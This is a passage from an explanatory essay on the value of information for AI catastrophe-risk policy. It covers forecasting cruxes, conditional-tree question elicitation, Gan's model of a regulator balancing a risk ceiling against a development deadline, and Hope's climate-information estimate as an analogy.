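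For each side, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the danger, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. It makes sense to expect trusted people to change their minds only for good reasons. But nobody can commission a change of mind as a study, and the forecasts don't show what evidence would cause one.

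Progress in AI capabilities is a common topic in this debate, but most questions about it scored low. One asked whether by 2030 AI would find the key parts of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, or to any unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The concerned group gave this a median chance of 10% and the sceptics 20%, but the answer would hardly change either side's forecast. The median concerned participant would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, while the median sceptic would put it at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

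### Getting better questions from experts

If the best cruxes score only a few per cent, there might be better questions that nobody has thought of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method for finding them. They asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters, in interviews, to name an event with at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 that would greatly change their estimate of AI extinction risk. They then asked what event by a later date would change it further if the first had happened, and usually repeated this step once more. This produces a *conditional tree*, a chain of possible events with a new forecast at each branch. The interviews produced 75 questions.

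Eight superforecasters then rated some of these questions alongside popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant.

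The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffective response, was on average 6.34% as informative as an oracle. The best question from the websites, about whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

This is encouraging evidence for the interviews, but the comparison is biased towards them. The interviewers asked for events that bear on extinction, while visitors to a forecasting website mostly pick questions that interest them. McCaslin and colleagues also cut the 75 questions to a shortlist partly with quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters. This first cut was unreliable, because it removed the question that later came top, which the team restored in a second survey. The averages also depend on a few strong opinions, and every question had at least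 one rater who would learn little or nothing from it.

Even after a ninefold improvement, a question can have no value for a decision. On average, the eight superforecasters put the risk of extinction at about 0.26%. A yes to the top question would multiply that by about 23, to roughly 6%, which is far below the 25% at which delaying becomes better in the base example. The superforecasters also tended to learn more from questions about concrete harm than from questions about whether developers had managed to align AI, which are the closest to asking how hard alignment is. A government that wanted to persuade people like them would probably do better to document real incidents than to fund studies of alignment theory.

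### When the unknown is how well safety research works

Gan considers a regulator who has to write rules for AI companies before anyone knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. This *productivity* partly corresponds to the distinction between easy and hard worlds in the base example. If it is high, a modest delay makes AI much safer, and if it is low, even a long delay achieves little.

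The regulator wants to keep two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the chance that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in any month. A *development deadline* prevents any advance in AI from being delayed by more than a year, because a foreign rival would need about that long to catch up. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, making its models more capable and doing safety research.

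Gan takes the starting numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose model Lifland used. In the example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. A system of outside risk assessment would cut that chance to 40%. Gan represents the system as a year's pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce the risk by the same amount. At this *fitted* productivity, a month of research at the company's usual effort removes 8.3% of all later danger.

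Safety knowledge reduces danger by a factor of e^(−S), where S is the amount of knowledge so far. Without it, the final model would pose a danger of 2.82 a month just by operating, which would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month. The company therefore needs

S = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

If it put all its computing power into safety, it would gain about 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity and would need 17.2 months. It has 30 months, which is 18 months of full-speed development plus the permitted year of delay. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value (17.2 divided by 30), even 30 months of only safety research would not be enough, and no rule can meet both guarantees.

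The company also has to develop the AI, so it needs more margin than that. Under Gan's plan, *learn-then-replay*, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of that power instead of half and put the rest into safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value.

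| Productivity the regulator can rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can it guarantee both promises? | Customer services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe if productivity is at the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some values below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Everything below a value between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| Everything below 0.69 | Yes, with a year of learning | 13% | 2% |
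| Everything below 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% | 8% |

Better evidence about productivity lets the regulator choose a shorter learning period and leave more computing power for customers. The 13% loss comes early because customers would get nothing for 30 months. Even under the plan with the smaller loss, customers would go without about half of the first two years' services.

### Why the saving is not an EVPI

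The difference between 13% and 4.1% resembles the value of learning that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value, but it isn't an expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Gan's regulator has no prior, so it doesn't weigh how likely a low productivity is. It makes a worst-case guarantee, which must hold at every productivity it can't rule out. An EVPI would average over everything the regulator might learn, including that both promises are impossible to keep.

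Suppose a regulator who can already rule out anything below 0.69 thinks there is a 50% chance that a study would also rule out everything below the fitted value. The expected saving is half of 8.9%, or about 4.5% of five-year services. This is closer to an EVSI, but calculating it requires a probability that the guarantee doesn't provide.

The two plans also leave different risks. At the fitted productivity, the riskier plan saves 8.9% of services but raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 8%. A regulator choosing between the two should keep the safer plan if it would give up more than about 1.5% of services to avoid one percentage point of catastrophe risk, and the good news would then save it no services. Gan reports services and risk separately and doesn't convert one into the other, so the model can't be used to decide which regulator is right.

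Many people would also reject the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan cites a forecasting group that put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. He finds that a lower figure leaves the productivity bounds unchanged, but this is because he lowers the regulator's ceiling in proportion. If the danger were smaller and the ceiling stayed the same, the company would need less safety knowledge to meet it.

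How long safety knowledge stays useful matters more. If half of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to the strongest ones, learn-then-replay works only if safety research is more productive than the fitted estimate. Audits of today's models are also limited by how well findings carry over to later models, which nobody has measured in either case. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in terms of danger removed.

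Even so, the model shows why people who would never promise a ceiling should care how productive safety research is. One proposal reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which slows development. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it spreads the same progress over more months in which a dangerous model is running. In most versions of the safety technology he tries, the rule makes AI much safer. Whether it is best to slow development this way could therefore depend on how productive safety research is.

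### An estimate from climate science

Economists have made fuller calculations for climate change, another problem where the best policy depends on an uncertain fact. Chris Hope of Cambridge published one in 2015 as "The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response". The transient climate response is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled. The related climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from that doubling.

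Hope used PAGE09, a computer model that combines the physical climate with the costs of cutting emissions and of damage from warming, and represents uncertain inputs as probability distributions. He looked for the emissions path with the best expected result, then calculated the gain if scientists roughly halved the range of uncertainty about the climate's response and policymakers adjusted emissions accordingly. The gain was about $10.3 trillion in 2005 dollars if the information came in time to change emissions in 2020, and about $9.7 trillion if it came by 2030.

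The result is an EVSI because scientists would only narrow the range. It depends on contestable estimates of damage and assumes the world would act on what it learned. But it combines a probability distribution for the unknown, a set of actions and a common unit for the results, which the AI studies have only separately. A similar calculation for alignment would need a distribution for its difficulty (from something like the institute's forecasts), a model of delay like Gan's and an agreed value for the harm from a catastrophe.

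Hope's figures also fall by only about 6% when the information comes ten years later, since people can still correct most of an emissions path after a decade. Someone who launches a superintelligence may be unable to reverse the decision, in which case information that came after the launch would have no value to them.
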